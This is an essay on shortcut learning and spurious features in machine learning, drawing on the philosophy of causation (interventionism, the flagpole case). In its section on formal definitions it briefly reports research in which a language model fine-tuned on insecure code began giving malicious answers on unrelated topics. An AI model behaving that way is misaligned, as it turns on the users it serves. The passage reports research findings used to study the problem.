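# Which Input Features an AI System Ought to Rely On: What Theories of Causal Relevance Can Settle

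## What it means for a system to rely on a feature

A feature, or cue, is any property of the input that a machine learning system can use to reach its output, such as a colour in a photograph, a word in a review, or a shadow on a road. The target is the quantity that the designers want the system to predict or act on. Designers choose the target, but in most modern systems the features emerge from training and are often ones that nobody had in mind.

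Suppose a car uses a camera to find obstacles on the road ahead. By day, almost every vehicle has a dark shadow beneath it, and a network trained on driving footage can learn to use that shadow. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) examined one such network, which failed to detect a fridge and a dog in a street scene until they added a shadow under each. Is it a mistake for the network to rely on the shadow?

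Engineers have deliberately designed driving systems to use the shadow under a car as a cue, even though a shadow is not an obstacle. *Shadow-Based Vehicle Detection in Urban Traffic* (Ibarra-Arenado et al., 2017) describes a detector that first looks for very dark patches of road, because so little light gets into the narrow gap under a car that the road there is darker than its surroundings on sunny days, on overcast days and even when the car is itself in the shade. The paper calls the shadow a "reliable cue" in daytime. The system in *A Vision-Based Driver Assistance System with Forward Collision and Overtaking Detection* also uses the shadow to estimate the distance to the car in front.

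Other engineers try to get rid of shadows. *A video-based real-time adaptive vehicle-counting system for urban roads* reports that the shadows of vehicles cause large detection errors in bright daylight, and therefore calls shadow elimination essential to any vehicle detection algorithm. Ibarra-Arenado, Tjahjadi and Pérez-Oria, three of the five people who built the 2017 detector, later treated shadows as an obstacle too, in *Shadow Detection in Still Road Images Using Chrominance Properties of Shadows* (2020), but there the task was finding the road and its lanes. A nuisance feature is one that the output ought not to depend on for a given task, so shadows can be evidence when the task is finding cars and a nuisance when it is finding lane markings.

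### Many rules fit the same examples

A classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect examples paired with the right answers, called labels. They run each example through the function, measure how far the output is from the label, and adjust the numbers to shrink the gap. After many rounds, they test the function on examples they held back, normally from the same source. The trained function is a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs. This procedure measures how well the outputs match the labels, not how the function arrives at them.

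*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on new pictures made in the same way, so no number of such pictures can show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. If they had varied the sizes instead, the pixel-counting rule would have failed.

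Moving the shapes is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on. An environment, or domain, is a setting in which someone collects data, such as one hospital or one city's roads by day, and it has its own probability distribution. Two rules can agree on almost every case in one environment because the features they use occur together there, then disagree in another environment where those features no longer occur together.

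A less artificial example comes from grammar. "The dog is hungry" becomes a question when "is" moves to the front, and a learner could take the rule to be "move the first *is*" or "move the *is* of the main clause". The two rules give different questions only for sentences like "The dog that is barking is hungry". For *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), researchers took Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese and removed the sentences that favour a rule about phrase structure over a rule about word order. The remaining text doesn't decide between the rules, so if a model trained on it prefers one, something other than the text must explain the preference.

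*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave the general problem its current name. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-back data from the training domain, and the paper found this to be common in deep learning. Statisticians already knew that many models can fit the same data equally well; *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces their name for this, the Rashomon effect, to Leo Breiman in 2001. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that, in medical imaging, statistically significant differences can arise between training runs of the same model that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's chance choices. Average performance can also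 hide the damage. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports a finding from Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT that the model with the best average performance can, in a new setting, be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data.

However, training favours the easy rules among those that fit the data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens in ordinary classifiers. Once an easy feature lets the model label most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to further adjustment, so there is little pressure to learn a harder feature. The model then overfits to the minority of examples where the easy feature doesn't help. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for one simple network. The true rule is an exclusive-or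 (yes when exactly one of two conditions holds), and the data also contain a simpler cue that correlates with the answer. The simple cue competes with the true one and inevitably dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as it can be. So finding that a network uses shadows shows that they were easy to use and worked on the training data, but not whether the network should have used them.

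### Reliance as a counterfactual

A feature can sit in the data, and go along with the right answers, without the system making any use of it. To say that a system relies on a feature is to say what its output would have been had the feature been different. Write the input as a pair (*s*, *r*), where *s* is the value of the feature and *r* is everything else, and write *f* for the system. The system relies on the feature at that input if

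*f*(*s*′, *r*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *r*) for some other value *s*′.

Reliance comes in degrees, depending on how many inputs give a different output when the feature is changed, and how large the difference is. Philosophers would call the feature causally relevant to the output, meaning that some intervention on the feature (a change that can affect the output only through the feature) would alter the output or its probability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) expresses the same idea in the standard notation, do(*v* = *v*′), with all other external factors unchanged. It also warns that researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" to mean information in a network's internal activity, not a property of the input.

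*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) gives the example of a program that rates the sentiment of film reviews. If changing only an actor's name in a review changes the rating, the program relies on the name. The paper also proves that statistical checks on the data cannot replace this test. A predictor that ignores a feature in the counterfactual sense will satisfy certain independence conditions in the data, but satisfying those conditions does not limit how much the output would change if someone changed the feature.

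In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on language models. In one of the mathematics datasets used to train Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX (typesetting code for formulas), compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of the answers use a Python algebra package. The researchers added LaTeX to a different set of mathematics questions without changing the mathematics. Tülu 3's use of the package rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because it has no access to the package and often makes up the results. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the model's data-extraction exercises. Its answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed on the same rewritten questions, which is good evidence that the new wording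 had not simply made them harder.

The phrase "everything else" is ambiguous because the features of an input can influence one another in the world. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant with five features, including income, expenses and cash flow. Income on its own counts as a cause of the decision only because a change in income affects the other features. If the five are treated as independent, no single feature is a cause on its own. So "Would the bank have decided differently if she earned more?" and "Would the output change if someone edited the income field?" can have different answers. Reliance, as defined above, concerns the second question.

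Images pose a further difficulty because their features overlap. Erasing the dark band under a car also removes the contrast between the car's lower edge and the road. A single edit to the picture therefore will not settle whether the network was using "the shadow" or "a sharp edge at the bottom", and the answer depends on how finely one describes the feature.

### Three ways for a feature to predict

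Whether a system relies on a feature depends on how the feature affects the system's output, but whether that reliance is sound depends at least partly on how the feature and the target are related outside the system. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. There are three simple causal graphs for a feature that predicts a target.

The feature may be a cause of the target. Boiling an egg longer makes its yolk firmer, so a cook who predicts firmness from boiling time is relying on a cause.

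The target can also cause the feature. People infer fire from smoke, but the fire causes the smoke, so fanning the smoke away doesn't put out the fire. Smoke is an anti-causal feature here, meaning that it is an effect of the target, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Much of machine learning has this form. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) models prediction tasks in general this way, with the labels and some unobserved factors producing the data. The dark band under a car is also anti-causal, because the car creates it by blocking the light, and painting a dark band on the road would not produce a car.

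In the remaining graph, two arrows run from a shared cause, one to the feature and one to the target. For example, a drop in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings on a storm, but pushing the needle by hand does not affect the weather. In statistics, a spurious correlation is either an association of this sort or a coincidence. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes how machine learning researchers have moved from this conventional meaning to a looser one that covers any association a model should not exploit. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of a set of restaurant reviews that tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. Swapping one word for the other would not change the reviewer's opinion, yet the word predicts the opinion. In another set of reviews, the correlation could easily be reversed.

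Barometers and sushi have the same causal graph, yet most people would trust the barometer. They differ in stability, the degree to which a relationship holds as background conditions change. The link between pressure and storms holds in many places, while the link between sushi and complaints may not survive a move to another city. Requiring a feature to be a cause of its target doesn't help, because that would exclude smoke and barometers along with sushi. The direction of the arrows still matters in practice. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that both the right way to train a predictor to ignore a feature and the protection this gives in a new domain depend on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

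### Shortcuts and the intended solution

When a system relies on the wrong feature, this is usually called a "shortcut". Geirhos and colleagues proposed the term in 2020 as a common name for problems that already had many names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner. Psychologists who work with animals called it unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were using the smell of the paint.

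By their definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended solution still works. For example, a cow detector that relies on grass does well on cows in pastures but fails on a cow on a beach. Misgeneralization is a related idea, in which a system behaves competently in new conditions but follows an unintended rule or goal.

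Both definitions depend on the word "intended", which seems hard to remove. Every rule fails on some data. A rule that finds cars by their outline will fail in thick fog, but few people would call outlines a shortcut. Somebody therefore has to choose which differences a system ought to withstand. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test must have a well-defined intended solution, but they write that which solution is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They don't equate the intended solution with what a human would do, since in medicine one may want a system that outperforms humans.

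More formal definitions have followed, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed definition. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow verbal instructions, each task comes with its own visual cue during training. In the test, the robot gets the instruction for task A in a scene with the cue for task B, and the researchers count how often it attempts B. This is a clean measure of reliance, but the definition stipulates at the outset both an "intended policy" and the cue's irrelevance to the task.

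*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features without referring to intentions. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but carries no such information during deployment. On this definition, the dark band under a car could be spurious for a system that learned by day and works by night, but not for one that works by day. That seems sensible. The definition does require someone to specify the conditions in which the system will work. This is a smaller requirement than an opinion about what driving really involves, but those conditions still can't be determined from the training data.

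The first question to settle is what makes reliance on a feature legitimate. It might be that the feature causes the target, that the link between them will hold where the system has to work, that the designers had the feature in mind, or something else. The second is whether anyone can answer the first without a human prior, an assumption about which features matter that comes from people and not from the data. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that learning in general can do without such assumptions, since in their view data "cannot replace making assumptions". Their toy problem illustrates this. A convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, would not have gone by the corners in which the stars and moons appeared, but only because engineers had built in the assumption that position does not matter. That assumption suits stars and moons but can be a bad one on the road. *GVDepth*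 (2024), a method for judging distance from a single camera on a ground vehicle, deliberately builds in the opposite assumption, because the camera sits at a fixed height and the point in the image where an object meets the ground shows how far away it is.

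## How machine learning researchers decide that a correlation is spurious

Anyone who wants to stop a system from using the wrong features must first decide which features are wrong. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers make that decision in 287 papers. Only 12 papers defined "spurious" in explicitly causal terms, as statisticians do. Most relied on another test, such as whether the correlation would hold on new data or whether a person would use it.

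### The survey

Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for open-access papers that matched "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and had at least one citation, and found 713. They drew 200 at random, then discarded weak preprints and papers on unrelated subjects, such as "shortcut connections" in neural networks. That left 49, and they added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. They coded these 65 papers separately, then compared notes and agreed on four headings, which they call pragmatic frames. They then screened the other 513 papers, kept 222 and sorted them under the same headings.

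| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It will not hold on new data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| Using it does harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal (explicit causal definition) | 12 | 4% |

A paper could fall under several headings, so the counts add up to more than 287. They are also less reliable than they look. The authors settled the codes by discussion, and in the second round they already had their four headings. They looked for a fifth and found none, but people tend to find the categories they expect. The search may also have missed researchers who think in causal terms and write about "confounding" without using the word "spurious", in which case 4% is an underestimate. Still, the gap between 126 and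 12 is too large for these problems to explain.

### What each frame leaves open

Researchers most commonly judge a correlation by whether it will last. Bell and Wang quote a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did before. Every rule fails on some data, so if a correlation had to hold everywhere, all correlations would count as spurious. Bell and Wang compare this to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method is best on every problem. Researchers must therefore have a limited range of new data in mind, but they rarely say what it is. One paper uses the phrase "natural distribution shifts", which does not narrow the range much. Photographs from another city and photographs from another continent are both natural shifts, but a correlation may hold on the first and fail on the second.

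Relevance depends on what the task is. Izmailov and colleagues wrote in 2022 that spurious features are "not inherently relevant to the learning problem". In work on images, this usually means that only the object is relevant, not the background. Bell and Wang reproduce a picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, of someone posing with a freshly caught tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has a label for "tench" but none for "person" or "angler", so only the fish is relevant to the label, though the person was presumably the reason for taking the photograph. In the Waterbirds benchmark, a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is treated as irrelevant, although a birdwatcher would surely take a lake as some evidence of a water bird. The pictures don't determine what the task is. Ignoring the lake makes sense if the task is to recognise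 birds by their bodies, but much less sense if it is to make the best guess about a bird in the wild.

Other researchers use human judgment as the standard. In 2023, Yue and colleagues described spurious correlations as those that "would not be identified as rationales to the prediction task by human". Bell and Wang object that people differ. Most psychological research has studied participants from Western, industrialised societies, and some findings about visual perception changed substantially when researchers repeated the studies elsewhere. It is also unclear why human practice should be the standard in fields such as medical diagnosis, where the aim is often to do better than people.

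The harmfulness frame covers several different complaints. Limisiewicz and colleagues, also in 2023, wrote of spurious correlations "stemming from biases and stereotypes present in the training data". In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so a classifier of hair colour tends to use gender. Researchers call this spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm in this case. Their example of online abuse is harder. Abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so the mention of such a group is a real and stable predictor of it. But a filter that uses this predictor will also remove harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay. The correlation generalizes but using it does harm, so whoever builds the filter has to decide how much more abuse to miss in order to silence fewer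 users.

Bell and Wang use a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal marker in hospital X-rays to show that one failure can be a fault under all four frames, for different reasons. The frames diverge on the shadow under a car. The shadow is not part of the car, so anyone who counts only the object as relevant would have to call it spurious. The correlation generalizes from one sunny day to the next but not to a dark night. And a network that overlooks a dog because the dog has no shadow gives reason to worry about harm, however high its average accuracy.

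This vagueness probably causes practical problems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that do best on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and they advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark that most resembles their own problem. One would expect such disagreement if the benchmarks embody different ideas of what a model should ignore. The disagreement does not prove that they do, because Bell and colleagues also concluded that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance.

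### Is "not" a spurious word?

Researchers who work on language have argued more openly than most about what makes a correlation spurious. Suppose a program has to decide whether a film review is favourable. If critics mostly like a certain director, the director's name will predict a favourable review. The word "not" will predict an unfavourable one. Should the program ignore both?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, count both correlations as spurious, along with that of "amazing" and every other single word. Meaning, they argue, comes from words in combination, and a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear inside a negation or a sarcastic remark. They define a competency problem as one in which no feature gives any information about the label by itself. With two labels, this means that

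*p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every single feature *xᵢ*.

When a word appears more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, some machine learning researchers attribute the imbalance to the way people produce data. Suppose "amazing" would otherwise appear equally often in both, but someone collecting reviews discards each negative one containing it with probability *r*. Among reviews with that word, all the positive ones but only a fraction 1 − *r* of the negative ones remain, so the positive share rises from one half to 1/(2 − *r*), or about 56% if *r* is 0.2. That is hard to distinguish from chance in a hundred such reviews, but unmistakable in ten thousand. Collecting more data in the same way therefore doesn't remove the bias, and makes it easier for a model to pick up.

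Gardner and colleagues then tested every word in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number of them were correlated with one label, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to". A model trained on SNLI had learned these correlations. When the researchers gave it a single word as input, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the fifty words most correlated with that label than for the fifty least correlated with it. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect could be different in whole sentences.

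The definition depends on a choice of task, although it looks purely statistical. Gardner and colleagues concede that the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. It is a "red herring" only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses opinions.

Jacob Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this approach conflates two questions. A word is informative if it helps predict the label. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word would not change the label. Eisenstein wants to remove correlations in which a feature is informative but the label should be invariant to it. For example, the identities of a film's actors and director are informative about a review's sentiment, but the sentiment should be invariant to them.

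A word can also be uninformative and still matter. Let *β*₊ be the share of favourable restaurant reviews phrased like "was delicious", with the rest phrased like "wasn't disappointing". Let *β*₋ be the share of unfavourable ones phrased like "was disappointing", with the rest phrased like "wasn't delicious". The verb is uninformative about the opinion only if *β*₊ = *β*₋, and the adjective only if *β*₊ = 1 − *β*₋. Both hold only when *β*₊ and *β*₋ are each one half. No single word then predicts the opinion, as Gardner and colleagues require, yet changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses it. Reviewers write "was delicious" more often than "wasn't disappointing", so real data will almost always violate this requirement for reasons unrelated to bias.

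A statistical test can find correlations that might be spurious, but somebody has to know that a film's cast does not determine whether a review is favourable. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such knowledge of the subject. Eisenstein also points out that much of the early alarm about spurious correlations in language concerned negation words, yet neither informativeness nor invariance gives any reason to treat "wasn't" as more suspect than "delicious".

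Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to separate "not" from the director's name. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity: among examples that have the feature and the label, how often would the label change if something else replaced the feature?
- The probability of sufficiency: among examples that have neither, how often would adding the feature produce the label?

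A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since swapping "Spielberg" for another name leaves the review as favourable as before. The word "not" scores high on necessity, because removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning. It scores low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it, as in "not bad", which is mild praise. A good model should ignore the name and use "not" together with its context.

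Treating irrelevant and useful features alike can make a model less accurate. Joshi and colleagues gradually erased features from the internal representations of a model trained on sentence pairs. Erasing a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data made little difference to accuracy, but erasing the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is often necessary for the right answer, sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples. Balancing the training data doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much throws away meaningful signal.

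Reliance on a necessary feature is also harder to measure, because one has to change the context around the feature, and the result depends on which changes one makes. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs. In each pair, the two sentences share most of their words, but the second does not follow from the first. The model got 94% right on pairs from its usual benchmark and 56% on a challenge set built by other researchers. Part of that gap may come from unfamiliar grammar in the challenge set, such as the passive, rather than from reliance on shared words.

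Joshi and colleagues' distinction between necessity and sufficiency is more helpful than their definition of spuriousness. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this may make all features spurious, since context can modify the effect of almost any word. The definition makes "not" spurious even though they insist that a model must rely on it. Whether a model should use a feature then depends on necessity, and to estimate that, someone has to choose plausible replacements for the feature and judge what the altered sentences mean.

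### What formal definitions take as given

Some formal definitions presuppose which attributes are spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and a spurious attribute, which belongs to "the set of all possible spurious attributes". The survey names background and texture as typical members, but its definition gives no way of finding the others.

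Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, do better by starting from causes and focusing on features that often occur with a class but neither cause it nor result from it. The shadow under a car would not qualify, because the car casts it. Lynch and colleagues add that relying on these non-causal features is not always harmful, since people use context too. They call it harmful when the feature alone is enough to make a model assign the label to a picture that doesn't contain the object.

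A definition from 2026, in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, starts from the correct labels. A core feature is one that two inputs share exactly when they have the same true label. A shortcut exists only relative to some other feature and to a particular model. To compare colour with shape, say, one collects pairs of inputs that differ in colour and match in shape, and pairs that match in colour and differ in shape. For each kind of pair, one computes

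*S* = (share of pairs that the model puts in the same class) − (share that truly belong in the same class).

If *S* is lower for the pairs that differ in colour, the model is separating things by colour more than it should, and colour is a shortcut relative to shape. This definition is precise, but it assumes that we know the true label of every possible input, including the cow on the beach that the training data left out. For cows, that is a small assumption. The paper also proves that, if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it, so having a shortcut in this general sense is not very different from making mistakes.

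Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, use a model's own expectations instead of true labels. They study fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a narrow set of examples. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, but not when the same code came with an educational purpose. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the malicious persona was spuriously tied to the coding task. They turn this into an assumption they call "spurious means surprising", which holds that the persona produces unusually large adjustments during training because its pairing with the task was unexpected under the original model. Under this and two further assumptions, they prove that the spurious factor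 can be found from the adjustments alone.

That is an achievement, but surprise and error don't always coincide. A stereotype found throughout the original training text would produce very little surprise, while a newly discovered symptom of a disease might produce a lot. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues seem aware of this, since they recommend that someone inspect whatever the method finds and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it.

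In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for features that predict which texts people prefer. They screen out spurious ones partly by asking a language model whether a feature is related to quality. Another check excludes signals from outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted. Excluding these signals makes sense for someone who wants to know what makes a joke good, but someone who wants to predict how many votes the joke will get should keep them.

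### Is spuriousness in the eye of the beholder?

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious seems rarely to depend on a property of the data and more often on what developers or users intend. Their survey is good evidence of how researchers use the word "spurious", but it can't show that no objective criterion exists. Researchers might disagree because there is no right answer, because a sound criterion exists but few have adopted it, or because they use one word for several different objective properties. The rarity of causal definitions doesn't count against them either, since Bell and Wang suggest a practical reason for it. Researchers usually work from fixed datasets in which they cannot intervene on anything.

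Their better argument is that each frame requires somebody to supply something the data lack. But a judgement that depends on a choice can still be factual. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on which species eats it, and for a given species it is a question of chemistry. Likewise, once a developer has specified the conditions in which a system will work, whether a correlation holds there is a question of fact. Researchers can test by experiment what people rely on when they look at a picture. Harm is harder to settle this way than the other frames, because people who know every error rate can still disagree about which errors matter most.

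Researchers can sometimes prove whether a feature is relevant. The system in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* predicts which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms check which of two values is lower but ignore the size of the difference. Stretching the scale of values unevenly therefore doesn't change how the algorithms behave, as long as the values stay in the same order. The sizes of the gaps between values are thus irrelevant to which algorithm does better, regardless of what anyone intends or expects.

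The researchers trained one model on all the available features and another only on features that such stretching leaves unchanged. On stretched problems, the first model's *R*², a measure of how well predictions track the truth, dropped from 0.85 to 0.23, while the second model's stayed at 0.45. The first model had clearly been relying on something irrelevant. But it predicted far better on the original problems, because the irrelevant features in them happened to correlate with relevant ones. A developer who expected only problems like those would have had good reason to prefer the first model.

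## What the interventionist theory of causation says about a shadow

Few of the papers in Bell and Wang's survey defined "spurious" in causal terms, but philosophers have worked out in some detail what such a definition would involve. The most influential account in the philosophy of science is the interventionist theory, which James Woodward set out in 2003. It starts from the everyday idea that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way changes the second.

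### What counts as an intervention

"The right way" is hard to define. Suppose someone moves a barometer's needle by hand to find out whether it causes storms. If she checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms although it has no effect on them. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the barometer case to show that freedom isn't enough, since the experimenter sets the needle freely. A drug trial can go wrong in another way, because giving patients a pill may raise their hopes and so help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

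Woodward's conditions are meant to exclude such cases. Let *X* be whether there is a dark band on a stretch of road, and *Y* whether a car is standing there. Some process *I* changes the band. It counts as an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* only if it meets four conditions:

- *I* is the only cause of *X*. If *I* is a coat of black paint, the road must be dark whether or not anything casts a shadow on it.
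- *I* does not cause *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. Driving the car away gets rid of the band, but it also gets rid of the car directly, so it is no test of whether the band keeps the car there.
- Nothing that causes *I* also affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. An oil stain darkens the road, but popular parking places collect both oil and cars. Finding cars near oil stains would not show that dark patches attract cars.
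- *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were. Painters who close the lane have changed the traffic as well as the road.

An intervention doesn't have to be carried out by a person. Tar falling off a lorry could meet the conditions, just as a painter could. The theory can also cover causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

With interventions defined, causal relevance is simple. *X* is a cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* or the probability of *Y*. The do(*x*) notation separates setting a variable from merely observing it. For the barometer,

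*P*(storm | needle low) ≠ *P*(storm), but *P*(storm | do(needle low)) = *P*(storm).

The size of an effect can depend on background circumstances, so Woodward defines effects relative to those circumstances, *B*. The effect of changing *X* from *x*′ to *x* is the difference between the value *Y* would take in *B* if an intervention set *X* to *x* and the value it would take if an intervention set *X* to *x*′ instead.

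The theory defines an intervention in causal terms, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts. Woodward accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious. To find out whether dark bands attract cars, one needs to know something about paint, oil and lane closures, but one doesn't need to know the answer already. That seems right, and it explains how experiments can teach us anything. It also means that nobody can apply the test without some causal knowledge. A network trained only on driving footage has no way to verify that any event in the footage was an intervention.

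### One shadow and three effects

Whether the shadow is a cause depends on which effect we mean. In driving, there are at least three candidates.

A shadow is not causally relevant to the presence of an obstacle, because changing the shadow does not change whether the obstacle is there. Painting a dark band on an empty road does not put a car there, and using a lamp to remove the shadow under a parked car does not remove the car.

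Now suppose the effect is a label. Many datasets get their labels from human annotators, who look at each picture and mark where the cars are. A painted band might lead an annotator to mark a car that isn't there, particularly in a small or blurred picture. If so, the shadow is one of the causes of the label. Annotators could be tested on this, and the results might differ between groups.

The last candidate is the network's output. For van Dijk and de Croon's network, the shadow was a cause, since adding one changed the output. But a pasted shadow also adds edges, which may affect the output independently of the darkness, so an experimenter should also try a pale patch of the same shape. If the pale patch changes the output as much, "shadow" was the wrong description of the cue, which is a question of proportionality.

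On an interventionist theory, a shadow can be a cause of a network's output even though it is a lack of light. A gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death because watering it would have kept it alive. Similarly, a shadow is a cause of the output if lighting the shaded area would have changed that output. A simple process theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a cause to be linked to its effect by a continuous process that transfers energy, momentum or something similar.

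Whether the shadow is "causal" therefore depends on the effect in question. It does not cause the obstacle, it may cause the annotator's label, and it does cause the output of at least one network. If relying on a feature were legitimate only when the feature causes the target, the same network's reliance on the shadow might be illegitimate when its designers want it to find obstacles but legitimate when they want it to predict annotators' labels.

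### The flagpole

Philosophers have argued for sixty years over a case involving a shadow. The case bears directly on whether an AI system should rely only on features that cause the target.

Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. On his view, an explanation makes us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. Sylvain Bromberger found a counterexample. Most people now tell it about a flagpole, but Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, quote his original version, about the Empire State Building. Light travels in straight lines, so the height *H* of the building, the length *M* of its shadow and the angle θ of the sun above the horizon satisfy

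tan θ = *H* / *M*.

When the sun is at 60 degrees, a building 1,454 feet tall must cast a shadow 839.5 feet long, so we can deduce the shadow's length from the building's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions for an explanation, but only the first explains anything. The building is as tall as it is because of its architects and builders, not its shadow.

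The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits Wesley Salmon with one obvious diagnosis, that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. The interventionist theory makes this precise. Adding a floor to a building would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow, say by putting up a screen beyond its tip, would not change the building. We can therefore use the height to work out what the shadow would have been had things been different, but we can't use the shadow in this way to learn about the height.

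Khalifa and his co-authors think this diagnosis is incomplete, because some explanations that run in only one direction are not causal. For example, at every moment, two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. This follows from a mathematical theorem and the fact that temperature varies continuously around the circle, and no account of the local weather would explain why such a pair must always exist. Khalifa and his co-authors therefore prefer to explain the asymmetry by asking which inferences hold up when competing inferences fail.

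Nobody in the debate about explanation objects to the inference from the shadow to the building, and a surveyor can correctly measure a tower by its shadow. Hempel's account arguably failed because it described what it takes to expect something, when his subject was what it takes to explain it. Detecting obstacles only requires grounds for expecting them, so an inference from a feature to the target can be sound even if the feature doesn't cause the target.

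### Witchcraft and salt

We still need a way to tell good inferences from bad ones, since many non-causes are useless. In another old counterexample to Hempel, from Henry Kyburg, a witch hexes table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, but the hex doesn't explain why. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

He was right about deductions, but irrelevant details can do a good deal of harm in rules learned from examples. Suppose someone trains a classifier to predict what will dissolve, using a collection in which all the salt has been hexed and none of the sand has. The rule "hexed things dissolve and other things don't" fits every example, but it wrongly predicts that ordinary salt won't dissolve.

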